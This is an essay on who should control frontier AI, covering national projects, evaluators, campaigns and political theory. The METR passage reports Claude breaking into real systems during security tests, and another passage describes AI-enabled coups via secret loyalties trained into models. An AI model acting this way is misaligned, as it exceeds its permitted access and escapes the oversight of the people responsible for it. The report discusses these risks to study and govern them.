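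Nuclear power is probably the most useful comparison, because an accident could harm many people who are not customers. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) examined American reactors that regulated utilities had sold to companies competing in electricity markets, and found that safety did not get worse and may have improved. The owners before and after the sales were mostly private, so this is evidence about stronger profit incentives, not nationalisation. A strict federal regulator also keeps inspectors at every plant and can shut one down, while no AI developer faces similar oversight.

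Governments are also bad at regulating themselves. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities under American laws on clean air and safe drinking water. The public facilities broke the rules more often and were less likely to be penalized. A regulator can threaten a company with a fine or closure, but a fine on a public body mostly moves money between public accounts, and closing it may hurt voters. A federal agency would find it especially hard to stop an AI project that the president wanted to succeed.

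### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) compares having a single project with having several. It tentatively concludes that merging the competing projects would do more harm than good, but stresses that nobody should be confident either way.

A merged project would have far more computing power than any single developer. At the end of 2025, the five largest American developers together used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100 chips by Epoch AI's median estimates, 3.5 times as much as OpenAI, the largest of them. Much of that computing power serves customers, so not all of it could go into research. Forethought expects a large public project to be more bureaucratic and to lose some of the new ideas that competition produces. A merged project could therefore be faster or slower than today's leading companies.

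Speed might even help safety. If the United States were two years ahead of China, it could stop for a year at a dangerous point and still be ahead. But a government that had justified the project as a way to beat China might find such a pause politically impossible. The lead could also shrink if China responded by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal the weights or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the chips.

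Merging American companies into a single project would reduce racing between them, though teams within the project might still compete. Rules that applied to all companies could also slow them down without a merger. Competition also has some safety benefits, because companies look for flaws in each other's models and publish safety research to appear more responsible than their rivals.

Having fewer projects also means fewer chances for a fatal mistake. If five developers each had an independent 2% chance of losing control of a dangerous model, the chance that at least one did so would be about 10%. A single project that was as careful as each of the five would carry only a 2% risk. But its risk could be several times higher if it moved faster or had no rival to notice its errors.

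Weights would probably be harder to steal from a single project, because it would have fewer systems to protect and more help from intelligence agencies. It would also be a more attractive target. Forethought thinks that merging projects would do more to keep weights away from criminals and small states than from China, which has the skill and the strongest motive to steal them. The Manhattan Project had extreme security, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs still passed the design of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union, whose first bomb in 1949 was a close copy. Instead of merging projects, the government could require every developer to meet very high security standards and help them do it.

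### Seizing power with AI

The main reason Forethought leans against a single project is that it would concentrate power. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country illegally needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and many coups failed because these people refused. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this obstacle by doing their work. They identify three sources of danger:

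- AI systems that replace human staff and are loyal to one leader instead of the law
- secret loyalties, which a developer trains into a model and which other people fail to detect
- exclusive access by a small group to much stronger AI than anyone else has

Company leaders and heads of state have different advantages in a plot to seize power. The leader of an AI company can use a new model before anyone outside knows it exists, and may have staff who can build a hidden loyalty into it. But the company has no army, and it needs electricity, chips and permits that a government can withhold. A rival developer might also have a model strong enough to expose the plot.

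A president already commands the armed forces and the police. The government could openly put AI into both, call it modernisation, and ask the developer to make the models obey orders from the top. A private developer can currently refuse. Anthropic did, and its refusal at least started a public argument and a court case. Employees of a state project could object or resign, but the project itself would have no separate legal right to refuse.

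Corporate seizure of power is the greater danger if one company gets far ahead and the government does not understand what the company has built. If a leader already controls the developers and is willing to break the law, the greater danger is seizure by the state. A single national project could combine the advantages that companies and states each have in seizing power, because one small group would have the strongest models, the technical staff and the support of the armed forces.

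For nuclear weapons, however, Hart and colleagues favor public ownership. A private owner could threaten the country, and the government would have to wait for a clear breach of contract before acting, whereas it can dismiss a general as soon as it suspects disloyalty. This is a good argument against private armies, and it would apply to an AI company whose models had become as dangerous as nuclear weapons. But it assumes that the threat comes from the general rather than from whoever has the power to dismiss the general.

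An allied or international project might be safer in this respect, because no leader could give orders alone. This would require the members to have real control over the weights or the data centres. If these were all in the United States, the American government could seize them, whatever rights the treaty gave the other members.

### Safeguards for a single project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether a single American project would be a good idea but suggests how to make one safer. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever training had grown by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a dangerous new ability. For urgent warnings, the project could copy CRITIC, a system that American intelligence agencies introduced in 1959. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours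 to less than one.

A board of technical experts would have to approve the training of new models and any expansion of what AI systems may do. Congress would make the board's decisions legally binding. Senior managers and technical staff could each trigger an emergency pause. At fixed checkpoints, the project would have to make the case that continuing was safe. Staff could dissent anonymously through a representative. Internal auditors would check how the project handled risk, and a separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

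These are good protections against accidents. Warnings like those OpenAI's executives reportedly dismissed would have to reach people with the power to stop the work, and the staff who gave them would have legal protection.

They do much less to stop a president who wants to misuse the project. The reports go to the board and to officials in the executive branch, so a warning about those officials could be sent to the officials themselves. Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes that a geopolitics division prepare for an internal power grab, but that division would be part of the project too. The board offers more protection if the president cannot dismiss its members for disagreeing. Recent court decisions have made such independence harder to guarantee.

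Secrecy would weaken congressional oversight of a national AI project. During the Second World War, most members of Congress voted to fund the Manhattan Project without knowing what the money was for, and Harry Truman learned the project's full purpose only after becoming president. A modern AI project would be too large to hide, but the government could still classify what its models could do. A few members of Congress with their own technical staff and direct access to test results would provide better oversight than a committee that relied on the project's briefings.

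Forethought has not seen a plan for constraining such a project that seems nearly strong enough, because a project with enormous power could ignore its rules. It suggests giving the project less power from the start. The project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models close to the best available with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Outsiders would then have the tools and expertise to notice a hidden loyalty in a model or resist a takeover. Alternatively, several companies could continue to train models but need approval from one central body before training a significantly more capable one. Either arrangement would leave more than one organisation able to build and examine advanced AI, although sharing the models would make them easier to steal.

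## What auditors, campaigners, employees and citizens can influence

Companies and governments hold nearly all the formal power over frontier models. People who neither hold public office nor own a model mostly have to work through someone with power, such as a judge, an attorney general or a chief executive who worries about the company's reputation.

| Means | What gives it force | Who can ignore it |
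|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Access to inside evidence, and a reputation that makes a bad verdict embarrassing | The company, unless a law attaches a consequence to the verdict |
| Lawsuits and complaints | A court or regulator can compel the company to act | Anyone the law does not let the claimant sue |
| Campaigns | Publicity, and officials who can use the campaigners' arguments | Companies and officials who need nothing from the campaigners |
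| Collective action by employees | Scarce skills, and rivals who are hiring | Managers who expect few people to leave |
| Whistleblowing | Inside evidence, and legal protection against retaliation | An authority that lacks the power or staff to follow it up |
| Citizens' panels | The developer's promise to use the result | The developer |

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models and reviews what developers say about their risks. Participation is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), but the maker of Grok did not.

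Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, assesses the risks of its models as they stood on 15 July. One section covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would do little harm, that severe misalignment it has missed is very unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the remaining danger. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low", having called it "very low" in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

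In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR. They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, but did neither. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented and kept all its conclusions.

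METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This is weak reassurance, because it will no longer hold as the models improve. METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

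The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### What followed

METR published the review on 20 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced five days earlier that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, so the review's publication cannot have caused the change. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave up its veto over their conclusions. Anthropic can still redact non-public information, but METR may say that information was redacted and whether the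 findings depended on it.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but 1.3 times or three times as fast would not have surprised them. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster.

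That is a decent reason to keep the details from competitors, but it hardly justifies showing them to only one outside group. A second evaluator could check METR's reasoning under the same secrecy rules.

METR exposed one difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it wrote internally. According to Brinsa, the public August report said AI had sped up Anthropic's research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company had plausibly already passed it. METR reviewed that part of the report separately. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, though METR cannot make Anthropic act on its findings.

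The most concrete effect of outside review so far was the partly accidental discovery of a case in which Claude had broken into real systems. In July Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests and found three such cases. While collecting transcripts for METR in August, it noticed a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth case, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

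Six evaluators, each reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, would have needed well over 600 years to do that scan by hand. Anthropic used Claude to review the 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. Even evaluators with very good access will therefore depend on AI tools, probably the company's own.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. The last point is plainly right, because a bank cannot remove its supervisors. Gyges supports the point about closeness with METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts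 lab staff. An accountant with comparable ties might have to give up the audit.

Bass (2026) claims in a social media post that METR depends on donors whose wealth is largely in Anthropic shares, and concludes that it "is on Anthropic's payroll". The post does not establish this, and METR says it accepts no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though the companies have given it free access and computing credits. But donors can have conflicts of interest too, and under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. A full list of METR's donors and their holdings would help settle the matter.

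METR's published work is some evidence against capture. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version. But METR has agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion in each of these reviews. Nobody knows how the company would treat an embedded team that told it to stop training.

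More independence would not make up for the lack of settled testing methods. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field cannot develop safety standards if outsiders have to trust the opaque judgment of a few people. Within Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust could also have requested an outside review of the August report but had not, according to Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

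### Two campaigns

The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring had a traceable effect. In April 2025 more than fifty California nonprofits petitioned the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Two weeks later Not For Private Gain published a letter to Bonta and his Delaware counterpart, Kathy Jennings. Its signatories included former OpenAI employees and the economist Oliver Hart. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, and said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both attorneys general.

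Jennings had opened her review six months before the letter, so the campaigners did not prompt it. They supplied legal arguments and made it harder for either official to approve the original plan quietly. Their influence depended on the officials' power over charities.

Later in 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, as part of its lawsuit with Elon Musk. The company said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the criticism. That is a fair question about any group that opposes a company while its rival is suing it, but the legal bill alone may deter a small charity from speaking out again.

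The September 2026 letter asking President Trump to publish the government's testing framework has had no known effect. ARI and its co-signatories sent copies to the leaders of both parties in Congress, but Trump can keep the framework secret without anyone's consent. A request under the Freedom of Information Act would at least give the agency a legal deadline to respond and allow the requester to go to court, although agencies can withhold classified material and trade secrets.

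Critics with no legal power over a company can sometimes embarrass it into answering them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of Encode, who had listed nine actions that seemed to contradict Anthropic's stated concern for safety. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled three of them better, including its leaked draft bill and a letter to Congress about Claude's break-ins. He defended the most consequential action, Anthropic's decision to drop its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that its models were safe enough.

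### Lawsuits

A lawsuit is the only one of these means that can compel a company to act, but the company must have broken a law. Authors who sued Anthropic over its use of their books relied on copyright law. In June 2025 a federal judge ruled that training a model on lawfully bought books was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files, but the settlement gave the authors no say over training.

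Someone who thinks a developer is taking reckless risks usually has no comparable claim. Courts mostly compensate people for harm that has already happened, which is too late if the harm is a catastrophe.

### Employees and whistleblowers

Employees can put more pressure on a company's board than outsiders can. In 2023, OpenAI's staff helped bring Sam Altman back as chief executive after the board dismissed him. In doing so they defeated the company's formal safeguard, so employee power does not necessarily favour caution. Staff often own shares, which gives them a reason to want growth.

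In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, under which Google was helping the Pentagon to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025. Palantir took over much of the Maven work, so the protest had little effect on what the military got.

The July 2026 statement by AI company employees avoided this problem because it called for ways to slow automated AI development everywhere. Cotra notes that by late September both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. The slowdowns followed a series of incidents with the companies' models, so it is hard to say how much the employees' statement contributed.

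A whistleblower can act alone but risks their career. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise never to criticise the company. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the news site Vox published the terms.

California's SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a catastrophic risk to the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates. The law protects only staff whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who discovers a problem may have to rely on weaker general laws.

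### A thousand people write rules for Claude

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked roughly 1,000 Americans what rules an AI system should follow. They chose participants to resemble the US population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online platform where people submit statements and vote on each other's.

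Polis sorts voters into groups that tend to vote alike, and the researchers kept statements with support across the groups. They merged duplicates and reworded the rest for use in training. About half of the resulting "constitution" overlapped with the rules Anthropic's staff had written. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities.

Anthropic then trained two small models on different sets of rules. They did about equally well in language and maths, and the model trained on the public rules showed less social bias on a standard test. In 2024, Anthropic adopted one principle from the exercise, on respect for disability rights, for its commercial Claude 3 models. In January 2026, it replaced its list of principles with a long document written mainly by its own staff.

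Cohen and Suzor (2024) explain in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance* why such exercises tend to have small effects. The company chooses the participants and the questions, and judges which recommendations are feasible. Seeking consensus can also hide conflicts. In this case, the participants disagreed about whether an AI should put the common good ahead of individual liberty, so the public constitution left the question out. Anthropic's researchers still had to train a model that would respond in some way when a user raised it.

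### Whom people trust

Surveys don't show strong public support for either companies or governments controlling AI. In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 59% had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or none in the US government to regulate it effectively. The two questions were about different tasks, so the three-point gap does not show that people prefer corporate control.

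Gallup asked 3,128 American adults in spring 2025 who should test AI systems for safety, and 72% chose independent experts, more than chose the government or the companies. This suggests public support for organisations like METR, although few respondents can have known how such experts get access to the systems. The survey also predates the Pentagon dispute, the Fable order and the break-ins of 2026, any of which could have changed people's minds.

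### A right to challenge decisions

Cohen and Suzor want people affected by AI to have what they call contestability, the ability to challenge a company's decision and get a response. They name three conditions:

- People must be able to organise, which takes money, skills and an official route for collective complaints.
- Power inside the company must be divided, so that the people who made a decision are not the only ones who judge it.
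- Challengers need information that does not come from the company alone.

OpenAI's foundation could in principle meet the second condition, but most of its directors also sit on the company's board. METR partly meets the third. The first condition is probably the weakest at present. The EU's AI Act gives businesses that build on a general-purpose model the right to complain to the AI Office about its provider. Members of the public can complain about AI systems to national authorities, but those authorities do not supervise providers of general-purpose models.

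A stronger right might let a recognised group, such as a patients' association or a union, demand written reasons for a release within 30 days and complain to a regulator if the answer is inadequate. Companies would reasonably worry that competitors could use such complaints to delay their releases. The regulator could reduce this risk by letting releases go ahead while it considers complaints, and pausing one only where there is evidence of serious danger.

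Contestability also partly answers the objection that nobody elected these groups. A campaigner or evaluator would need some public authority to veto a model, but not to ask a company to explain itself, because the company or a regulator still makes the decision. The objection has more force when only a few well-funded groups can ask. Cohen and Suzor suggest that companies seeking wider participation would have to pay for much of it, which would make the groups more dependent on the industry unless someone else distributed the money, such as a regulator that collected a levy from developers.

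## What political theories say about who should be responsible

Campaigners and evaluators can ask a developer to explain a release, but someone still has to decide whether it goes ahead. Political theorists disagree about who should decide, and their reasons are easiest to see when we compare their answers to a single case.

Suppose a company trains a model that finds 1,000 serious flaws a week in widely used software, while the world's experts can repair only 100. Each week of full use adds 900 known but unfixed flaws. Defenders could use the model to learn which systems to protect or disconnect, and attackers could use it to break in. The company could earn billions of dollars by selling access. A hospital runs some of the affected software but has no contract with the company. Who may decide whether to release the model? If an attacker uses it to shut down the hospital, who must be held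 responsible? Who should get the profits?

### Three kinds of responsibility

People who ask who is "responsible" for such an attack may want to know any of these things:

- who caused the harm
- who had a duty to prevent it
- who is answerable for it, meaning who has to explain it to someone able to impose a consequence

Those who cause a harm, those who had a duty to prevent it and those who have to answer for it are often different. In May 2017, a computer worm called WannaCry disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. The American and British governments blamed North Korean hackers. The worm spread using an attack tool that the US National Security Agency had reportedly built and kept secret until it was leaked. Microsoft had released a patch for the underlying flaw two months before the attack, but many hospitals had not installed it. The hackers did most to cause the harm,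 while the agency arguably had a duty to report the flaw sooner and the hospitals had a duty to install the patch. No court has tried the hackers and the agency has explained very little, but British health officials had to answer questions from a parliamentary committee.

People arguing about AI often switch between different meanings of "responsibility". After the Minab school strike, Palantir said there was no evidence that its software had failed, a claim about cause. Its critics were asking about duty, specifically whether Maven should have checked for outdated records.

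*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) explains that some scholars worry about a "responsibility gap", in which a system makes a decision and nobody fully bears responsibility for it. If the model found a kind of flaw that nobody at the company had imagined, it could be hard to blame any particular engineer. But a legislature can name in advance who must explain an attack and who must pay for it, as it does when it makes employers liable for accidents that were not their fault. The gap therefore mainly makes it hard to assign blame, and is a poor reason to leave victims without an explanation or compensation.

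### Classical liberals and libertarians

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Friedrich Hayek (1945) pointed out that no single mind has all the knowledge an economy needs. Much of this knowledge is specific to a time and place, such as which machine is idle or which ship has an empty hold. Central planners work from statistics, which leave out such details. Hayek therefore wanted the people on the spot to decide, using prices for the information they lack. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of users use less of it without knowing why it is scarce.

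Some of the knowledge in the example is of this kind. A hospital engineer, unlike a ministry, knows which scanner can go offline on Tuesday night. This supports letting many defenders decide how to use the model, but it is a much weaker argument for letting the company decide on the release alone. Hayek conceded that well-chosen experts may have the best scientific knowledge, and a model's dangers are largely a scientific matter. He also described monopoly as a halfway house between central planning and competition, so a single company that decides for everyone can't rely on the case for competition. The company also can't learn from the price of access what an attack would cost the hospital. In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), Hayek accepted that prices fail when harm falls on outsiders, and that governments may restrict poisonous substances.

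Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) starts from the claim that individuals have rights nobody may violate, even for the good of society. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* explains that, for Nozick, owning something means having the right to decide what happens to it. On this view, a company may release its AI model and keep whatever buyers freely pay. But if it trained the model on stolen books, it would owe the writers compensation.

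However, the hospital and its patients have rights too. In his chapter on risk, Nozick argues that people may sometimes cross another person's boundaries without consent, for example by damaging property, if they compensate the victim fully. Where full compensation is impossible, as with death, they need consent first. An attack on a hospital can kill patients, and the company can't ask millions of them for permission. Nozick's rules could therefore forbid the release, even though he defends a minimal state.

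Nozick's theory might also require the state to compensate a company whose AI product it bans. Nozick let the dominant protection agency, an early form of the state, stop people from enforcing their rights in ways that put others at great risk. But the Fraser Institute's *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) notes that the agency must then compensate the people it restricts. Nozick had in mind people who lose something important in ordinary life, such as a person with epilepsy who is barred from driving. A company barred from selling a powerful hacking tool seems to have a weaker claim.

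A promise to compensate victims also does little if the damage exceeds what the company can pay. Suppose the company has $20 billion, and releasing a model brings a 1% chance of $500 billion in damage. The expected damage is $5 billion, but the company's expected bill is only $0.2 billion, because it can lose at most $20 billion. It would profit from releasing the model even if society lost heavily. Compulsory insurance would reduce this problem but not remove it. American nuclear operators, for example, share a pool of about $16 billion, and Congress would have to decide who pays for damage beyond that.

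The treatment of risk may be the weakest part of Nozick's theory. *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions* (Rabinowitz, 1978) calls his solution for risky acts that are not aggressive "radically mistaken". Nearly everything people do puts strangers at some small risk, so requiring consent for every risk would forbid driving. Libertarians can reply, correctly, that courts have long worked out which risks are reasonable, but relying on courts means that a public body decides how much danger an AI company may impose. Nozick also left open whether rights must give way when respecting them would lead to catastrophe.

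Adam Thierer's argument is closer to Hayek's. In the R Street Institute article, Thierer rejects even equity stakes and profit-sharing deals as "soft" nationalisation, because they share nationalisation's premise that AI is too important to leave to competitive markets. Thierer would presumably let the company release the model under laws that apply to everyone. This works if general law already covers the danger, but with 900 new unrepaired flaws a week, there may not be time to find out whether it does.

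### Liberal egalitarians

John Rawls began with citizens who are free and equal but disagree deeply about religion and how to live. Those who hold political power over the rest need to justify it in terms the others could accept. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls concluded that officials may use this power only under a constitution whose essentials all citizens can reasonably be expected to endorse. On basic questions, officials should also give public reasons, which don't depend on one group's faith or interests.

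A Rawlsian would therefore want a public procedure for the release, in which the legislature sets the rules and a regulator gives its reasons in writing. A patient could accept "Hospitals will get access 90 days before anyone else" as a reason, but not "Our investors expect growth." Whoever the law put in charge would have to answer for a bad decision, while courts would deal with the attacker and any negligence by the company.

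Rawls also held that inequalities are just only if they are to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged and everyone has a fair chance at the better positions. In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), he rejected welfare-state capitalism, in which a few people own most of the capital and the state then helps those who end up with little. He thought a just society would be either a liberal form of socialism or a "property-owning democracy", which spreads capital and skills widely from the start. Treasury Secretary Bessent's idea of putting AI shares into children's accounts resembles a property-owning democracy in form, but a 5% stake would leave nearly all the wealth and all the control where they are now.

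Nozick objected that free choices upset any fixed distribution. If a million people each pay 25 cents to watch a basketball star, the star ends up rich, and the state can restore the original distribution only by interfering repeatedly. Rawls's reply, which is fairly good, is that the state can set taxes and inheritance rules in advance without undoing any particular sale. The state doesn't have to confiscate an AI company's first billion, because the owners knew the tax rate when they invested.

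Rawlsians face two harder problems. Reasonable people can weigh the same risks differently, so requiring public reasons may rule out bad arguments without settling whether to release the model. Rawls also designed these principles for a single society, but the hospital may be in another country. Charles Beitz and others have extended the principles to the whole world, but there is no world legislature to apply them.

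### Freedom from a master's goodwill

The republican tradition, which is unrelated to the American party, starts from the difference between a free person and a slave. In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit argues that a slave is unfree even if his master is kind and never interferes, because the master could interfere at any moment. Pettit therefore defines freedom as the absence of domination rather than the absence of interference. One person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make.

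On this premise, the company's position is unacceptable even if the company behaves perfectly. The hospital stays open because a few executives decided to be careful, and they could change their minds. *Digital Domination* (2025) similarly argues that today's systems already subject users to arbitrary and unaccountable power. A republican would take the final decision away from the company but not give it to an unchecked minister, who would be another master. Whoever decides would have to follow known rules and face challenges from the people affected. Republicans have less to say about profits, except that nobody should become rich enough to escape control or so poor that they depend on others.

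Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, prefers to define liberty as protection from wrongful interference and from the risk of it. Suppose one company has a 1 in 1,000 chance of misusing an AI model and another has a 1 in 10 chance. By Lazar's definition, the first company poses one hundredth of the risk to people's liberty, but a strict republican must call both cases domination. Lazar argues that we neither can nor should eliminate every possibility of domination, and that the republican ideal mixes up liberty, equality and self-government.

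Pettit can answer that the aim is to control power, not to abolish it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), he suggests that citizens control their government well enough if they can regard an unwelcome decision as tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will. A hospital that lost a fair hearing before a regulator could see the result that way, but would have no reason to see a private company's decision that way. This seems a good answer about who should decide, but it doesn't help much with comparing two companies in the meantime, where the probabilities matter a great deal.

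Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) treats the workplace as a form of government. For Anderson, a government exists wherever some people can order others about and punish them for disobeying, and it is private when the people who take the orders have no say in how it is run. Most American employers fit this description, since they can dismiss staff for almost any reason. At an AI company, engineers who think a model is unsafe may have to help release it or lose their jobs. Anderson would give workers stronger legal rights and a voice in management.

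Critics reply that workers can resign. Anderson answers that Mussolini was still a dictator even though Italians could emigrate. The critics' argument is stronger in AI than in most industries, because a skilled engineer can easily find another job. But resigning is not an option for the hospital's patients, who never signed a contract with the company.

### Socialists and economic democrats

Karl Marx wrote in notebooks from 1857 and 1858 that machines embody the accumulated knowledge of a whole society, but their owners take the profit. Language models fit this description unusually well, since developers train them on the writing of millions of people. A socialist concludes from this that the public should own the models, decide on their release through democratic institutions and share the gains.

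The political scientist Robert Dahl reached a similar conclusion without relying on Marx. In *A Preface to Economic Democracy* (1985), he argued that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it is also justified in governing a company. In both, he reasoned, leaders make decisions that bind the members, and the members are competent to judge them. Dahl wanted employees to own and govern companies that would still compete in markets. This avoids much of Hayek's objection to central planning, because no ministry would need all the knowledge required to plan the economy.

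In the example, however, employee ownership could make things worse. If 5,000 employees owned the company and expected $5 billion in profit from the release, each would stand to gain a million dollars. Staff with valuable shares helped to defeat OpenAI's board in 2023. Dahl's principle gives a vote to people bound by the company's orders, and the hospital's patients are not among them. An economic democrat could add public representatives to the board or let a regulator overrule the employees. Both are sensible, but the patients would then rely more on public control than on employee ownership.

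State ownership would give every citizen an indirect say, though a government that owned the model would also want it to succeed. *The Proper Scope of Government* by Hart and colleagues helps show when public ownership prevents hidden harm, but it is not about who has a right to decide.

Georg Diez, in openDemocracy's *Frontier Politics*, complains that frontier labs act almost like states without democratic oversight, while democratic politics still uses institutions from the 19th century. Diez wants new public institutions to copy some of the labs' methods, such as small teams that can quickly change course. That would help a public body keep up with the model, but Diez does not describe how the body would decide on a release or how voters could stop it.

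### Public utilities and antimonopoly

Anglo-American law has long given some private businesses public duties. Innkeepers and ferry operators had to serve anyone who could pay a reasonable price. In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877), the US Supreme Court let Illinois cap what Chicago's grain warehouses charged, because farmers had almost no other way to get their grain to market. The premise is that a business has power over people when it controls something they can't do without, so the public may set the business's terms without owning it.

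*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) applies this tradition to AI because several layers of the AI supply chain are highly concentrated. Their earlier brief, *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), warns that concentration can hurt users, hold back innovation and threaten national security and resilience. For example, if every hospital relied on one company's flaw finder, a single failure would leave them all exposed. The Open Markets Institute's *Envisioning and Governing AI in the Public Interest* adds the risks of surveillance, manipulation and the capture of public infrastructure.

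In the example, a regulator would set the conditions of release and make the company serve all qualified defenders on equal terms. The company would answer to that regulator for its service, and to courts for negligence. Regulators could limit its profit with the usual formula for a utility:

allowed revenue = operating costs + (allowed rate of return × capital invested)

If the company spends $3 billion a year on operations and may earn 10% a year on the $20 billion it has invested, it can charge customers $5 billion a year in total. If they would have paid $12 billion, they keep the other $7 billion. The company can still do well, but it can't raise its price to the most that a frightened customer, such as a hospital, would pay.

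Economists have known since the 1960s that this formula can reward waste. If the allowed return is higher than the cost of borrowing, the company gains by investing more than it needs to, and an AI company could do that by building oversized data centres. A duty to serve everyone would also need exceptions, because serving attackers would be disastrous. Utilities already have exceptions for danger, so a power company may refuse to connect a building with unsafe wiring. For AI, a regulator could give hospitals and software makers access first and deny it to anonymous buyers.

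It is also uncertain whether any AI company has lasting market power. Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, points to DeepSeek, which caught up with the leading American companies using a fraction of the resources. If a rival can copy the flaw finder within months, regulating its price may be pointless. The antimonopoly argument is strongest for chips and data centres, which are much harder to copy. The argument alone also can't determine whether the model should be released. More competition may lower prices and reduce any one company's power, but it also increases the number of companies that could release such a model.

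### Decisions that belong to the state

Max Weber defined the state in 1919 as the body that successfully claims a monopoly on legitimate force within a territory. A model that could shut down hospitals and power stations is at least close to a weapon, and many people therefore conclude that the government should control it.

Open Forum's *Gods and demons*, by David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, supports this conclusion with an argument about accountability. A democratic state has a legitimacy that companies lack, because it exists to serve all its people and answers to them, while companies exist to make products and profits. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, Wroe found it defensible for the military to buy a model and decide how to use it, with civilian oversight. But he thinks this arrangement "doesn't scale", because governments can no longer act only as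 customers and occasional regulators as AI spreads through security and civil life. The answer might be a closer partnership, or even nationalisation.

On this view, ministers decide on the release and answer to the legislature for any harm. The argument is about force, so it does not settle who gets the profits. The state could compensate the company or let it keep selling to approved customers.

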